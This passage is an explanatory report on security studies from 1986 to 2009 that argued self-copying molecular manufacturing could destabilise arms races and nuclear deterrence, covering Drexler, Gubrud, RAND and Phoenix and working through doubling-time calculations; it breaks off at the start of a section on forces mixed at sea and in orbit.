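# Molecular manufacturing and nuclear stability: the security studies of 1986 to 2009 and their influence on superintelligence writing

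## What are molecular manufacturing and nuclear stability?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building large products with computer-controlled machines that position molecules. It does not yet exist in this general form. Between 1986 and 2009, a small group of writers argued that if it did exist and its factories could copy themselves, rival states would arm faster than ever before and might no longer be able to rely on nuclear weapons to deter attack. Parts of the argument later reached writers on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

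The argument combines engineering proposals from the 1980s and 1990s with a theory of nuclear strategy that dates mostly from the 1950s and 1960s.

### How molecular manufacturing would work

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which already warned about its use in war, and worked through the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, the molecules in a mixture collide at random. In Drexler's scheme, a tiny device holds a reactive molecule and brings it to a chosen spot on a workpiece, so that a bond forms only there. This is usually called mechanochemistry. According to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review by GiveWell, an organisation that advises charitable donors, Drexler proposed in *Nanosystems* that each device would position molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre (a ten-billionth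 of a metre) and carry out more than a million operations a second.

A million operations a second is very slow for building anything big enough to see. *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (Vandermolen, 2006), an article by a US Navy officer, estimates that one fabricator would need thousands of years to build a barely visible object. A simple calculation supports this estimate, since a cube of diamond a tenth of a millimetre across contains about 1.8 × 10^17 carbon atoms, and a device adding a million atoms a second would need about 5,600 years to finish it. The same device would need more than a trillion years to assemble a kilogram of carbon.

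The scheme therefore needs enormous numbers of fabricators working in parallel, and the proposal is for fabricators to build more fabricators. Drexler's target for making a one-kilogram object was under 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. That would take about 5 × 10^15 fabricators working at a million atoms a second each. Starting from one fabricator, 53 doublings are enough. Drexler also proposed that a production system could double its own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, and at that rate 53 doublings take about six days. These are unmeasured design targets from a theoretical study, and the six days assume that raw material, energy and cooling keep pace.

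Convergent assembly is the proposed method for turning the fabricators' tiny output into products of useful size. It joins small parts into larger ones and repeats the step until the product is complete. Vandermolen noted that if parts double in length at each stage, about 30 stages lead from a few atoms to a metre, since 30 doublings multiply length by roughly a billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), an article by Chris Phoenix, starts the joining with "nanoblocks", which would be large enough to hold a computer or a motor and small enough for one fabricator to make in a few hours. A product designer would arrange standard blocks without having to think about individual atoms, much as a programmer ignores transistors.

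Phoenix expected even a primitive factory of this kind to turn a design file into a product within hours. Vandermolen added that the same process would make both the prototype and the production run, so manufacturing could begin as soon as a design worked. Both points matter because slow testing and retooling hold back weapons programmes.

The security argument depends most heavily on the factory's ability to make another factory. Ordinary industry also reproduces itself, since machine tools make machine tools, but this takes years and a great deal of human labour. Phoenix thought that molecular manufacturing could double its capacity "in a matter of hours". The time a self-copying production system needs to double its capacity, called its doubling time, is central to the rest of this report.

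Almost none of this describes the nanotechnology that companies sell and governments fund. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which includes coatings, fine particles, carbon nanotubes and the features on computer chips. This work produces small components or better materials, which manufacturers build into products by conventional means. Phoenix judged its risks comparable to those of other materials science. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix limited their warnings of global catastrophe to molecular manufacturing.

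The shared name makes government budgets easy to misread. Vandermolen reported that the US programme's budget grew from $116 million in 1997 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2006. GiveWell reported that it exceeded $1.5 billion by 2015, but found no focused research effort towards molecular manufacturing and no scientific consensus that it is feasible. Rising spending on nanotechnology is therefore poor evidence that states were racing to build self-copying factories.

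### Assemblers, nanofactories and grey goo

Early descriptions centred on the assembler, a hypothetical nanoscale machine that builds structures with atomic precision, including copies of itself. Vandermolen described assemblers as free-floating microscopic robots. Each would need its own fabricating tools and systems for control, propulsion, communication and navigation, which would make the design very complicated.

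Later proposals replaced the swarm with a nanofactory, a self-contained appliance that holds many fabricators in fixed positions and supplies them with material, power and instructions from outside. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, described a version that Drexler had worked out in the early 1990s. Its devices are specialized and none can copy itself, but together they can make and assemble every component in the factory, so the factory can grow or produce a duplicate. Similarly, a well-equipped machine shop could equip another shop, even though no lathe in it can make a lathe unaided. The vocabulary never settled completely, and Phoenix in 2003 still wrote of a nanofactory "containing many assemblers".

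The move to nanofactories was largely a response to "grey goo", a possibility Drexler raised in 1986: tough, omnivorous self-copying machines could escape or be released, outcompete living things and consume the biosphere. Such a machine would have to survive outdoors, feed on whatever it found and copy itself without help. A fabricator fixed inside a nanofactory can do none of these things. GiveWell reports that Drexler came to believe grey goo could not happen by accident and would require deliberate design. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had drawn attention away from more serious matters, including strategic competition.

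War between states is a separate worry from runaway machines, because states could order weapons from factories that work exactly as intended. Replacing assemblers with nanofactories removes most of the danger of an accident but does nothing to prevent an arms race, since a bank of nanofactories can still double in size by building more of them. Guidelines against free-living replicators, such as those from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, have the same limitation, because a government could follow them fully and still rearm in weeks.

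### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, which works only if the retaliating weapons can survive the attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disputed the assumption, made by many commentators in the 1950s, that any two nuclear-armed states would deter each other automatically. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American defence research institute RAND, took up a journalist's example in which the Soviet Union has ten thousand missiles and the United States has ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs. The journalist thought attacking even so small a force would be madness. Wohlstetter calculated that a bomber in a strong shelter at its own separate base would have about one chance in a million of surviving the barrage aimed at it.

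On this view, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. An opponent who blocks any one of these steps defeats the deterrent, so good enough civil defence could defeat it without destroying or intercepting any missiles.

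Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, gave the doctrine its official form. In the "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara (1967) called the ability to inflict unacceptable damage after a surprise attack an "assured-destruction capability". American forces then had more than 2,200 weapons on alert, and McNamara estimated that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. The United States could therefore lose four-fifths of its alert weapons and still carry out the threat if the rest reached their targets. When both sides have this capability, the condition is called mutual assured destruction.

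The opposite of assured destruction is a disarming first strike, which eliminates the other side's means of retaliation. It is the extreme form of counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. In the "No Cities" speech, McNamara (1962) presented counterforce as the more humane choice, arguing that the aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy military forces and spare civilians. But an effective counterforce capability also threatens the weapons the other side relies on for deterrence.

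The United States spreads its nuclear weapons over three kinds of launcher to make a disarming strike harder. It has kept this "triad" of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers since the early 1960s (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the triad began largely because each military service wanted a share of the nuclear arsenal. The strategic case for it came later.

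The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), chaired by Brent Scowcroft, made that case in detail. Missiles in underground silos are accurate, quick and easy to command, but an enemy can target their fixed locations. Bombers take hours to arrive, but they can take off on warning and still turn back. Submarines can hide for months, which lets a government hold their missiles in reserve, but they are harder to communicate with.

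The launchers also protect one another through timing. If Soviet planners wanted their warheads to hit bomber bases and silos at the same moment, they would have to launch their land-based missiles first, because these had farther to fly. The United States would detect the launch and get its bombers off the ground. If the Soviets fired everything at once, warheads would hit the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before the silos, and the United States could launch its missiles in that interval. The Commission expected submarines to remain hard to find in the open ocean "for a long time", but advised against relying on them too heavily, since a breakthrough in submarine detection would then leave nothing to fall back on.

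### Crisis stability and arms race stability

Strategists use "stability" for the hope that military forces will not themselves push two governments into a war that neither wants. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* traces the term mainly to the economist Thomas Schelling and reports that its users have never agreed on one definition. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, divides it into crisis stability and arms race stability. The same division matters for the nanotechnology argument.

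Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain much by striking first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analysed how it can fail. Each side may prefer peace but still consider attacking because it fears that the other will. Each must then consider that the other knows it is afraid and may attack for that reason, and as these fears build on each other, a small initial chance of war can grow. Whether it does depends on how much a side would gain by striking first.

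Missiles with several warheads showed how a weapon can increase the gain from striking first. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker has only 100 of the 200 warheads it needs to destroy the opposing force. If each missile carries ten, the attacker can use 20 missiles to destroy all 100 of its opponent's missiles and the 1,000 warheads on them, and still have 80 missiles left. Both sides can work this out, so both have a reason to fire early.

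By 1983 the Soviet Union had over 5,000 warheads on its land-based missiles, and the Commission judged that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of that force. The Commission proposed a small single-warhead missile as the more stable choice, but it also wanted the large multiple-warhead MX missile in existing silos in the meantime. The American deterrent still held because submarines carried about 5,000 more warheads. Chyba points out that multiple-warhead missiles invite attack far less on submarines than in silos, because the enemy cannot find the submarines.

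Arms race stability is a condition in which neither side gains much by building up faster than the other. The standard example is the Cold War dispute over missile defence. In 1967 the Soviet Union was deploying a defensive system, and McNamara faced pressure to build a large American one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records the objection that the Soviet Union would respond by enlarging its offensive force enough to cancel the advantage. If a defence stops half of all incoming warheads, an opponent who doubles the number of warheads can get as many through as before, and both governments have spent a great deal of money. McNamara still announced a lighter system directed at China. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), whose preamble treats limits on defences as a way to curb the race in offensive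 weapons.

McNamara's argument that racing ahead was pointless assumes that the other side has time to respond before the lead becomes decisive. It had time because missiles, warheads and radars took both sides years to build.

### The claim about molecular manufacturing

Writers between 1986 and 2009 argued that this assumption would not hold once factories could copy themselves. The strongest version of their claim is that both kinds of stability would fail between roughly equal rivals with molecular manufacturing. A state that began building slightly later than its rival could end up hopelessly outnumbered, so each would want to start first. The weapons these factories made could also find and disable the forces needed for retaliation, including submarines. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, concluded that deterrence "will become obsolete", and expected much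 the same result if advanced AI fully automated weapons production, even without assemblers.

Mark Gubrud defines crisis stability more broadly than Chyba, who asks whether a crisis leads to the use of nuclear weapons. Gubrud considers whether any pre-emptive move would be advantageous, including mobilisation, forward deployment and the seizure of territory as well as outright attack. A confrontation could therefore be unstable in Gubrud's sense even if neither side used nuclear weapons.

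Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote the paper for a Foresight Institute conference. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small non-profit that Phoenix and Mike Treder founded, brought the warning to a wider public in the 2000s. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann studied which military uses of nanotechnology governments should limit before anyone deployed them in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005).

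## Where did the argument begin?

Much of Gubrud's 1997 argument was already in print. In 1986, Drexler had written that falling one day behind in molecular manufacturing could be fatal, and that a balance of power would not keep the peace. Gubrud used the Cold War theory of stability to explain why a balance would fail, and rejected Drexler's advice that the democracies should stay ahead.

### Drexler's leading force

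In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler discussed relations between armed states in two neighbouring chapters. Chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", considers an open-ended arms race between powers with self-copying assemblers. Drexler thought that the outcome would be hard to predict, but that the race would probably never happen. The country or alliance that was ahead, "the leading force", would first gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. If it doubted that it could win a race, it would probably use that advantage to stop others from catching up.

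The leading force could then build "active shields", automated defences that Drexler compared to the immune system. AI would help to design them. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, they would do a million years of ordinary engineering in one year. Any attacker would have only the resources it could gather in secret inside the protected territory.

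In chapter 12, "Strategies and Survival", Drexler explained why the alternatives looked worse. A worldwide ban would have no natural stopping point, because ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, and inspectors could not find microscopic replicators in a hidden laboratory. A secret American crash programme would be discovered, and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could. Under a balance of power, countries had been able to lag by several years and remain safe, but with fast replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

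Drexler also considered developing the technology jointly with the Soviet Union, which would at least keep the two sides level. The objection was that a balance of power could still be unstable. Two frightened gunmen with weapons drawn are evenly matched, but either can remove the threat by shooting first. Neither government could be sure that the other would not find a way to "strike a disarming blow with impunity".

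This comes close to a claim about nuclear deterrence. Drexler was writing about a balance that had kept "a measure of peace for four decades", and a second-strike capability is supposed to prevent a disarming blow. But in chapter 12 he did not explain how an attacker would destroy missiles in silos or find submarines, and he gave no calculation to support the figure of a single day. He also treated nuclear weapons as a serious obstacle in the meantime, calling the conquest of nuclear-armed powers "hardly a safe policy".

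Drexler recommended that the democracies keep their lead, run the work through open and trustworthy institutions, and invite Soviet participation. If they avoided threatening any government's control of its own territory, he argued, their opponents would "presumably see no advantage in attacking". This is the weakest step in his argument, because a Soviet planner who had read chapter 11 would have known that the leading force was likely to prevent rivals from catching up, and would have had good reason to act before it could.

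### The imaginary war games of 1991

Drexler returned to the subject in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book written with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. Its thirteenth chapter, *Policy and Prospects*, which is available on the Foresight Institute's website, contains four scenarios. In one, the world adopts nanotechnology without caution and a military laboratory releases a replicator that eats everything. In another, the democracies ban the technology and drive the research underground. The authors called the first scenario absurd and hoped the second would prove absurd too.

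They did not dismiss the third scenario. In it, the Cold War is over, and Japan, Europe and the United States are loosely allied but increasingly resent one another's economic success. A Japanese government laboratory builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods secret. A French laboratory soon succeeds by a different route, and an American project funded by the Department of Defense follows a year later.

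Strategists in all these countries then play nanotechnology war games and "come away shaken". The longer they look, the more ways they find for a technologically superior power to make "a safe, preemptive move" against all its opponents. Defences seem possible in principle, but nobody could build them in time. No government is especially hostile, but military planners have to prepare for what other countries could do, whatever those countries intend. The story ends with negotiations and weapons development in a close race.

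Even a leak-proof missile shield "looks practical" for a side with vastly superior technology and a thousandfold cost advantage in making military equipment. Such a shield would stop retaliating missiles at the fifth of Wohlstetter's six hurdles, getting through the enemy's defences, so the state behind it would have little to fear from them. The authors did not spell out this consequence for deterrence, and they wrote mainly about military advantage.

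The passage is also easy to misuse as evidence, because the strategists are characters in a story and the authors warned that their scenarios "don't represent predictions". In the fourth scenario, which ends happily, the industrial democracies develop the technology together, so each can see what the others are doing, and they restrict exports to the remaining dictatorships. The people who take nanotechnology most seriously see the least reason for conflict, because it can relieve shortages and pollution "without anyone taking anything from anyone else".

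### An admiral and two RAND reports

In the mid-1990s, people in the American defence establishment began to discuss related technologies, mainly asking who would get them first. *Future Technology-Driven Revolutions in Military Operations* (Hundley and Gritton, 1994) reported on two RAND workshops about where to increase defence research spending. The workshops started from the premise that breakthroughs in military technology would favour the first nation to apply them. Their five suggestions included insect-sized flying and crawling sensors and new molecular electronics, which are far less ambitious than self-replicating factories. Early in 1995, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists listed nanotechnology, AI and robotics among the fields whose security implications would need careful review.

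The best-known statement came from Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in his 1995 talk "Nanotechnology and Global Security". According to *Nano-tech*, an article summary from Stanford University's institute for international studies (FSI), he said that military applications of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons to radically change" the balance of power. He also warned that badly informed policymakers might restrict the technology, which would hold back useful commercial work while those outside the restrictions gained "an irrevocable advantage". In 1986, Drexler had raised much the same objection to local bans.

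Both remarks concern military advantage. A new technology can greatly change the balance of power and still leave the weaker side able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so Jeremiah's comparison is not a claim that deterrence would fail. He had left office and was speaking at a conference of Drexler's Foresight Institute, so his talk does not show what the Pentagon thought. It does show that the idea had reached someone who had recently held the second-highest post in the American military.

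RAND was more cautious. In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995) set out possible benefits, development risks and policy options, and noted that scientists and policymakers disagreed about whether the technology would be viable in the foreseeable future. They thought the field too immature for a credible road map and suggested a careful feasibility study instead. RAND's summary of the report describes the security concern as avoiding "technological surprises from foreign players" and does not mention nuclear deterrence.

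Calvin Shipbaugh, one of the two authors, later wrote about the subject in the US Army's logistics bulletin. According to the Foresight Institute's *RAND to US Army*, he wrote that if a full assembler arrived within 10 to 20 years and a useful replicator soon followed, the Army could have an impressive new way of supplying itself in the 2020s. The article urged the Army to watch for breakthroughs in assemblers. Foresight described Shipbaugh as one of its senior associates, which suggests that few people were interested in the subject yet.

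### Gubrud's target

Gubrud brought *Nanotechnology and International Security* to the Fifth Foresight Conference in 1997. The paper is labelled a draft for a talk, but the conference abstract lists it as a poster. It had no official standing, but it appears to be the first systematic analysis of molecular manufacturing in terms of arms race stability and crisis stability. Drexler had asserted that a short lag could be fatal, and Gubrud traced the danger to the way self-copying production grows. Gubrud also considered in some detail how new weapons and defences might defeat a nuclear deterrent.

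Gubrud's immediate target was American defence planning. *Joint Vision 2010*, a Pentagon pamphlet from 1996, promised "full spectrum dominance", and other official documents predicted that "global peer competitors" would appear between 2005 and 2025. The planners intended to stay ahead in military technology indefinitely. Gubrud thought they were repeating the common mistake of imagining their own side with future weapons while assuming the enemy would not advance.

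The 1991 Gulf War had encouraged the mistake. The United States and its allies won quickly with precision weapons, night vision and stealth aircraft, but they outnumbered an opponent that had no allies and whose technology was a generation behind. Their victory didn't show how a war between equals would go. Gubrud estimated that the United States led its nearest rivals in industrial technology by a few years at most. The main reasons other countries did not compete were that it was expensive and they had little reason to, and self-copying factories would remove the expense. Military strength would then depend first on a country's position in the technology race and second on its natural resources, and most countries had enough of these to support an arsenal far larger than any in history.

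In 1997 there was no such race, and Gubrud wrote that "no one is even close" to building an assembler. He thought the race would probably begin once assemblers seemed to be about five years' work away. The United States, Japan and Europe would lead it, and Russia, China, India and Israel would be among those who joined. He expected development costs to fall steeply, so even an enormous programme would give a country a lead of only a few years, and poorer countries would not be far behind.

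A lead of a few years is very large if a single day can be fatal. Gubrud accepted that a country with such a lead might be able to impose a world order that prevented any competitor from emerging. He doubted that this would happen, partly for political reasons. Nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was highly refined, politicians would probably lack the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal, and democracies would recoil from starting an unprovoked war. Meanwhile, other countries would be catching up. In this account, nuclear deterrence protects the countries that are behind until several states have the technology, and so helps create the conditions in which it later fails.

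Early nuclear history gives this some support. *Policy and Prospects* notes that nuclear weapons took 49 months to spread from one country to two. The United States had a monopoly during that time and did not go to war to keep it. That is only one case, however, and American leaders at the time did not believe that a rival could overtake them in days.

Gubrud also disagreed with the hopeful 1991 scenario about the effects of abundance. If countries could make nearly everything at home from local materials, world trade would decline, and so would a strong common interest in peace. Many people would lose their jobs at the same time. The oceans, Antarctica and space would become worth exploiting within a few years, and governments would disagree about who owned them. Gubrud considered this the most likely cause of serious hostility, even between friendly democracies.

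### The precedent of 1949 to 1962

Gubrud thought the closest historical parallel was the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic test and the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet bomb set off an all-out arms race. Throughout the 1950s, American forces prepared to launch a massive pre-emptive nuclear strike if a major war seemed inevitable, and they kept this plan even after the Soviet Union had a credible deterrent.

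Intercontinental missiles then reduced the warning of an attack to minutes. Planners had to assume that a first strike might destroy their bombers and missiles on the ground, which is why Soviet missiles in Cuba seemed worth a direct military challenge. Gubrud wrote that an American assault on the island would have been met with tactical nuclear weapons, and that both sides would probably have taken this as the start of a general war. After 1962, the arsenals kept growing and improving, but leaders on both sides had largely accepted that nobody could win.

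Gubrud concluded from this that the greatest danger comes while a powerful military technology is new. Missiles changed the situation faster than governments changed their plans, and molecular manufacturing would give governments far less time to adjust. This is a reasonable use of the precedent, but it does not support the paper's larger conclusion that deterrence would become obsolete. The dangerous period of the Cold War ended in a stalemate that both sides could accept. Whether molecular manufacturing would lead to a similar stalemate depends on the weapons it would produce, and the 1950s provide no evidence about those weapons.

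### Gubrud's remedies

Drexler had concluded that traditional arms control could not cope with nanotechnology, because nobody could verify limits on it. Gubrud agreed that a ban on using assemblers to make weapons was easy to dismiss as unverifiable. But he argued that the most threatening part of a build-up would be the number of weapons, and a large arsenal is much harder to hide than a laboratory. States could therefore promise not to build such arsenals or prepare the facilities for them, and let treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory.

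Such monitoring would provide little warning. If a factory can multiply itself in hours, an inspector who finds no stockpile on Monday knows little about whether there will be one on Friday. The promise not to prepare facilities would help with early systems, which Gubrud expected to need vats or other special surroundings, but it would become harder to check once factories could build those surroundings themselves. Gubrud also recognised that governments would probably withdraw from a weak agreement in a serious crisis, so they should set up the monitoring in peacetime. But that is when the public worries least about war, and arms control has no other natural supporters.

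Besides nuclear disarmament, Gubrud's main near-term proposal was a global treaty against putting or testing destructive devices in orbit and against aiming ground-based weapons at objects in space. The United States had recently tested an anti-satellite laser, which Gubrud called "appalling". Drexler had suggested in 1986 that banning space weapons might be the best way to reduce near-term risks, but was more interested in automated defences that would shoot down any large missile attack, whoever launched it. Gubrud also wanted governments to settle the ownership of resources in space and the oceans before anyone could exploit them.

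Gubrud's call for nuclear disarmament is in tension with the paper's argument that large nuclear arsenals could delay a country's vulnerability to a more advanced rival. Gubrud acknowledged this tension but still judged the existing danger of nuclear war inexcusable.

Gubrud saw only one way to avoid the confrontation in the long run, "an integrated international security system", which would be "in effect a single global regime". Countries would keep their own local laws but accept intrusive inspection and give up defending themselves independently. Drexler had wanted the democracies to use their lead to build a lasting defence, but Gubrud expected no lead large or long enough for that, so he had to rely on rivals agreeing to merge their security before the race began. He wrote little about how they would do it, beyond hoping that nations could develop common laws and norms by mutual agreement.

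## Why would self-replicating production make rivals race and strike first?

Gubrud expected several countries to acquire molecular manufacturing at about the same time. Much of *Nanotechnology and International Security* therefore concerns rivals with roughly equal technology and resources. Gubrud argued that each would feel pressure to start building weapons before the other, and to attack first once both had large forces.

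### How a short delay becomes a large disadvantage

In Gubrud's timetable, the whole arms build-up might take as little as a day, though early systems would probably be slower. The basic self-copying machines might each make a copy in as little as fifteen minutes, so within hours they could multiply until they ran short of material or energy. They would then build more specialised machines, which would make the finished weapons. Each of these later stages would take minutes to hours.

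While the machines are multiplying, a country that starts one generation late has half as many as its rival. Gubrud wrote that each lost generation would mean roughly "a two-to-one quantitative disadvantage in force levels". An advantage of only a few to one might guarantee the success of a pre-emptive strike.

A short formula expresses the argument. Suppose two countries begin with equal stocks of machines and the same doubling time T, but one starts later by a delay d. After a time t, the first country has multiplied its stock by 2^(t/T) and the second by 2^((t − d)/T). Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio between their forces:

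**2^(d/T)**

The elapsed time t cancels out, so the ratio stays constant for as long as both sides keep doubling. If the doubling time T is 15 minutes, a one-hour delay puts the late country four generations behind and leaves it outnumbered 16 to 1. If T is a day, the same delay leaves it outnumbered by about 1.03 to 1, which is too little to matter.

| Doubling time | One hour late | One day late | One week late |
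|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | race already over | race already over |
| 12 hours | 1.06 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16,000 to 1 |
| 1 day | 1.03 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 128 to 1 |
| 10 days | 1.003 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 year | 1.0001 to 1 | 1.002 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |

The effect of a delay therefore depends on the doubling time. A country that starts about 1.6 doubling times late falls behind by three to one. A government that needs a full day to detect a rival's build-up, decide what to do and start its own factories would fall that far behind only if the number of factories doubled in about 15 hours or less.

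If production doubled every 15 minutes, the government would have only 24 minutes before it was three to one behind. It might let computers start the build-up automatically, and a false alarm could then set off the race.

Gubrud thought exact equality was unrealistic because one side's machines would copy themselves faster. Even a small difference in speed has a large effect. If one country's machines take 15 minutes to double in number and the other's take 10 per cent longer, the faster country will lead by more than six to one after 30 doublings, even from an equal start. The slower country would need a 45-minute head start to be level at that point.

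Gubrud saw two ways such differences could lead to war. A country that knew it was weaker might begin early and in secret, then feel compelled to use its lead before losing it. Or a country with a large arsenal might see a competitor catching up quickly and attack while it was still ahead.

### What happens when resources run out

Thirty doublings turn one kilogram of machinery into about a million tonnes, roughly the weight of ten large aircraft carriers. This takes seven and a half hours if each doubling takes 15 minutes, or a month if each takes a day.

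Growth stops when material or energy runs out. Suppose two countries can each support a million tonnes of machinery, their machinery doubles every 15 minutes, and one starts an hour late. When the leader reaches its limit, the late country has one-sixteenth as much. The late country then keeps doubling, so the leader's advantage falls below three to one after about 36 minutes and disappears after an hour.

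The lead is therefore large but brief, which is bad for crisis stability. The leading government would know that its best opportunity to attack was about to pass, and its rival would know this too. Once the lead ended, the balance would depend on how much material and energy each country controlled, regardless of when it had started.

Gubrud expected the race to continue, with both sides redesigning their weapons and competing for more material in the oceans and in space. A country with an hour's lead could occupy disputed areas first, which might make a temporary advantage permanent. He also expected early skirmishes, because each side would want to capture and study the other's weapons.

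A country whose civilian industry already included a quarter of a million tonnes of suitable factories would be only two doublings from the limit, so it could finish building factories within half an hour of deciding to. Two such countries would have less to fear from a late start than two countries with a kilogram each, but both would always be close to full mobilisation. Gubrud doubted that governments would leave a very large gap for long between the weapons they could make cheaply and the weapons they had.

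### How long would a doubling really take?

Gubrud's figure of fifteen minutes, which he did not derive, probably goes back to Drexler. Freitas and Merkle quote a passage from *Engines of Creation* about a replicator made of a billion atoms. It handles a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, and after ten hours there are 68 billion copies. Drexler compared this to the speed of a bacterium. The comparison is accurate, since *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas 2000) puts the fastest bacteria at 15 to 20 minutes. But Drexler's example was a microscopic machine floating in a bottle of prepared chemicals, and an industrial system has much more to copy.

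The most detailed estimate for a whole factory is slower. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes a tabletop nanofactory that makes about four kilograms of product at a time. Phoenix estimated that one production cycle would take three hours and called the figure "plausible, though not defensible". A 15-minute cycle might be possible, but Phoenix thought it "may be overly aggressive".

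The factory also weighs about twice as much as it can make in one cycle, partly because it needs walls, computers and spare fabricators. Phoenix allowed an extra cycle for radiation damage and estimated that the factory would take three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours, to make a duplicate. If duplication takes twelve hours, a country that starts an hour late is about 6 per cent behind its rival, and one that starts a day late is outnumbered four to one. Gubrud's argument therefore still holds for this design, but governments would have hours to respond instead of minutes.

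Energy is a more serious obstacle. Phoenix estimated that building a kilogram of diamond would take about 140 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, the thirtieth doubling, which produces half a million tonnes, would require about 300 terawatts if it took 15 minutes. The world uses roughly 18 terawatts. On Phoenix's assumptions about desert sunlight and solar conversion, the solar collectors needed for that doubling would cover an area nearly as large as India. Freitas used a lower estimate from Drexler, about 28 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, which still implies 60 terawatts.

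A fixed power supply would also reduce the disadvantage of starting late. Suppose each country can supply one terawatt, about twice the average output of all American power stations, and that machinery doubles every 15 minutes when energy is plentiful. With Phoenix's energy figure, growth is exponential only up to about 1,800 tonnes of machinery, which takes a little over five hours to reach. After that, each country can add only two tonnes a second, however many machines it has. A country that started an hour late has one-sixteenth as much machinery as its rival when the rival reaches 1,800 tonnes. It has one-fifth as much when it reaches 1,800 tonnes itself, and ten hours later it is 10 per cent behind.

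Freitas found the same pattern for runaway replicators that consume living matter. Once their waste heat raised the temperature to the maximum allowed, each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before.

Factories could build their own power supply, but that takes time too. Phoenix thought a lightweight solar collector could recover the energy used to make it in "only a few days". Damon Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4: Cheap Power*, calculated that energy supply in an economy run by AI and robots could double in about ten days to a month, counting panels, storage, power lines and the factories that make them. The calculation leaves out molecular manufacturing, but Binder wrote that nanotechnology would face the same limits if it had to store power overnight or send it long distances. If it could do everything locally, doubling in several days might be possible.

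These limits apply to growth that has to generate its own power. A country could use existing power stations for a short burst, as in the one-terawatt example, so the first few hours could still be dangerous. But the energy limits make it unlikely that a country could go from a kilogram to a million tonnes in a day.

### Factories without assemblers

Gubrud extended the warning to AI-run factories without assemblers because any fully automated production system can in principle copy itself. He expected ordinary factories to copy themselves much more slowly than molecular ones. Freitas and Merkle compared proposed self-copying machines and concluded that those a metre or more in size would probably need months or years to copy themselves unless they used nanoscale manufacturing. A 100-tonne lunar factory that NASA studied in the early 1980s was designed to copy itself in a year.

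More recent estimates for robots are similar. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, tentatively estimated that a fully automated robot workforce might first double in about a year, given today's physical technology and abundant AI labour. They thought doubling times of days or weeks might eventually be possible, based on how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply. With a doubling time of a year, a country that starts a month late is outnumbered by only 1.06 to 1. A race at that speed would be fast by historical standards, but rivals would have time to notice it and respond. The argument about lost generations therefore adds little for automated factories until they double much faster than this.

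### Design, testing and delivery

Copying may not be the slowest step in producing weapons. Gubrud wrote that people, not materials or technology, set the scale of industrial production and had limited the pace of weapons development in the Cold War. His fully automated build-up therefore relies on AI that can replace human workers. Without it, engineers would still have to design, test and correct each weapon, and a factory that doubles in 15 minutes would not shorten a six-month test programme. Phoenix calculated that it would take about 40 days to get from one fabricator to a full nanofactory, but this schedule has the same weakness because it assumes that every design works the first time.

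Governments could avoid some of this delay by finishing their designs in peacetime and storing them as files. Gubrud warned that such "virtual" arsenals would make governments less confident that they could retaliate, because nobody would know what the other side could produce. A leader considering a surprise attack would also face this uncertainty, since the attack would rely on weapons that had never been used against the enemy's latest designs.

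The finished weapons would also have to reach their positions. A device would need about 23 days to travel halfway round the world at 10 metres a second, the speed Freitas assumed for small airborne replicators. Faster vehicles could carry many devices at once, and machines could copy themselves at sea if they found enough material and energy there. Either method would add steps to a build-up that is supposed to take a day.

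### Forces mixed together at sea and in orbit

Gubrud also argued that the confrontation would remain unstable even after both sides had built equal forces. The danger would be greatest in the oceans and near-Earth space, where no border separated the two sides.

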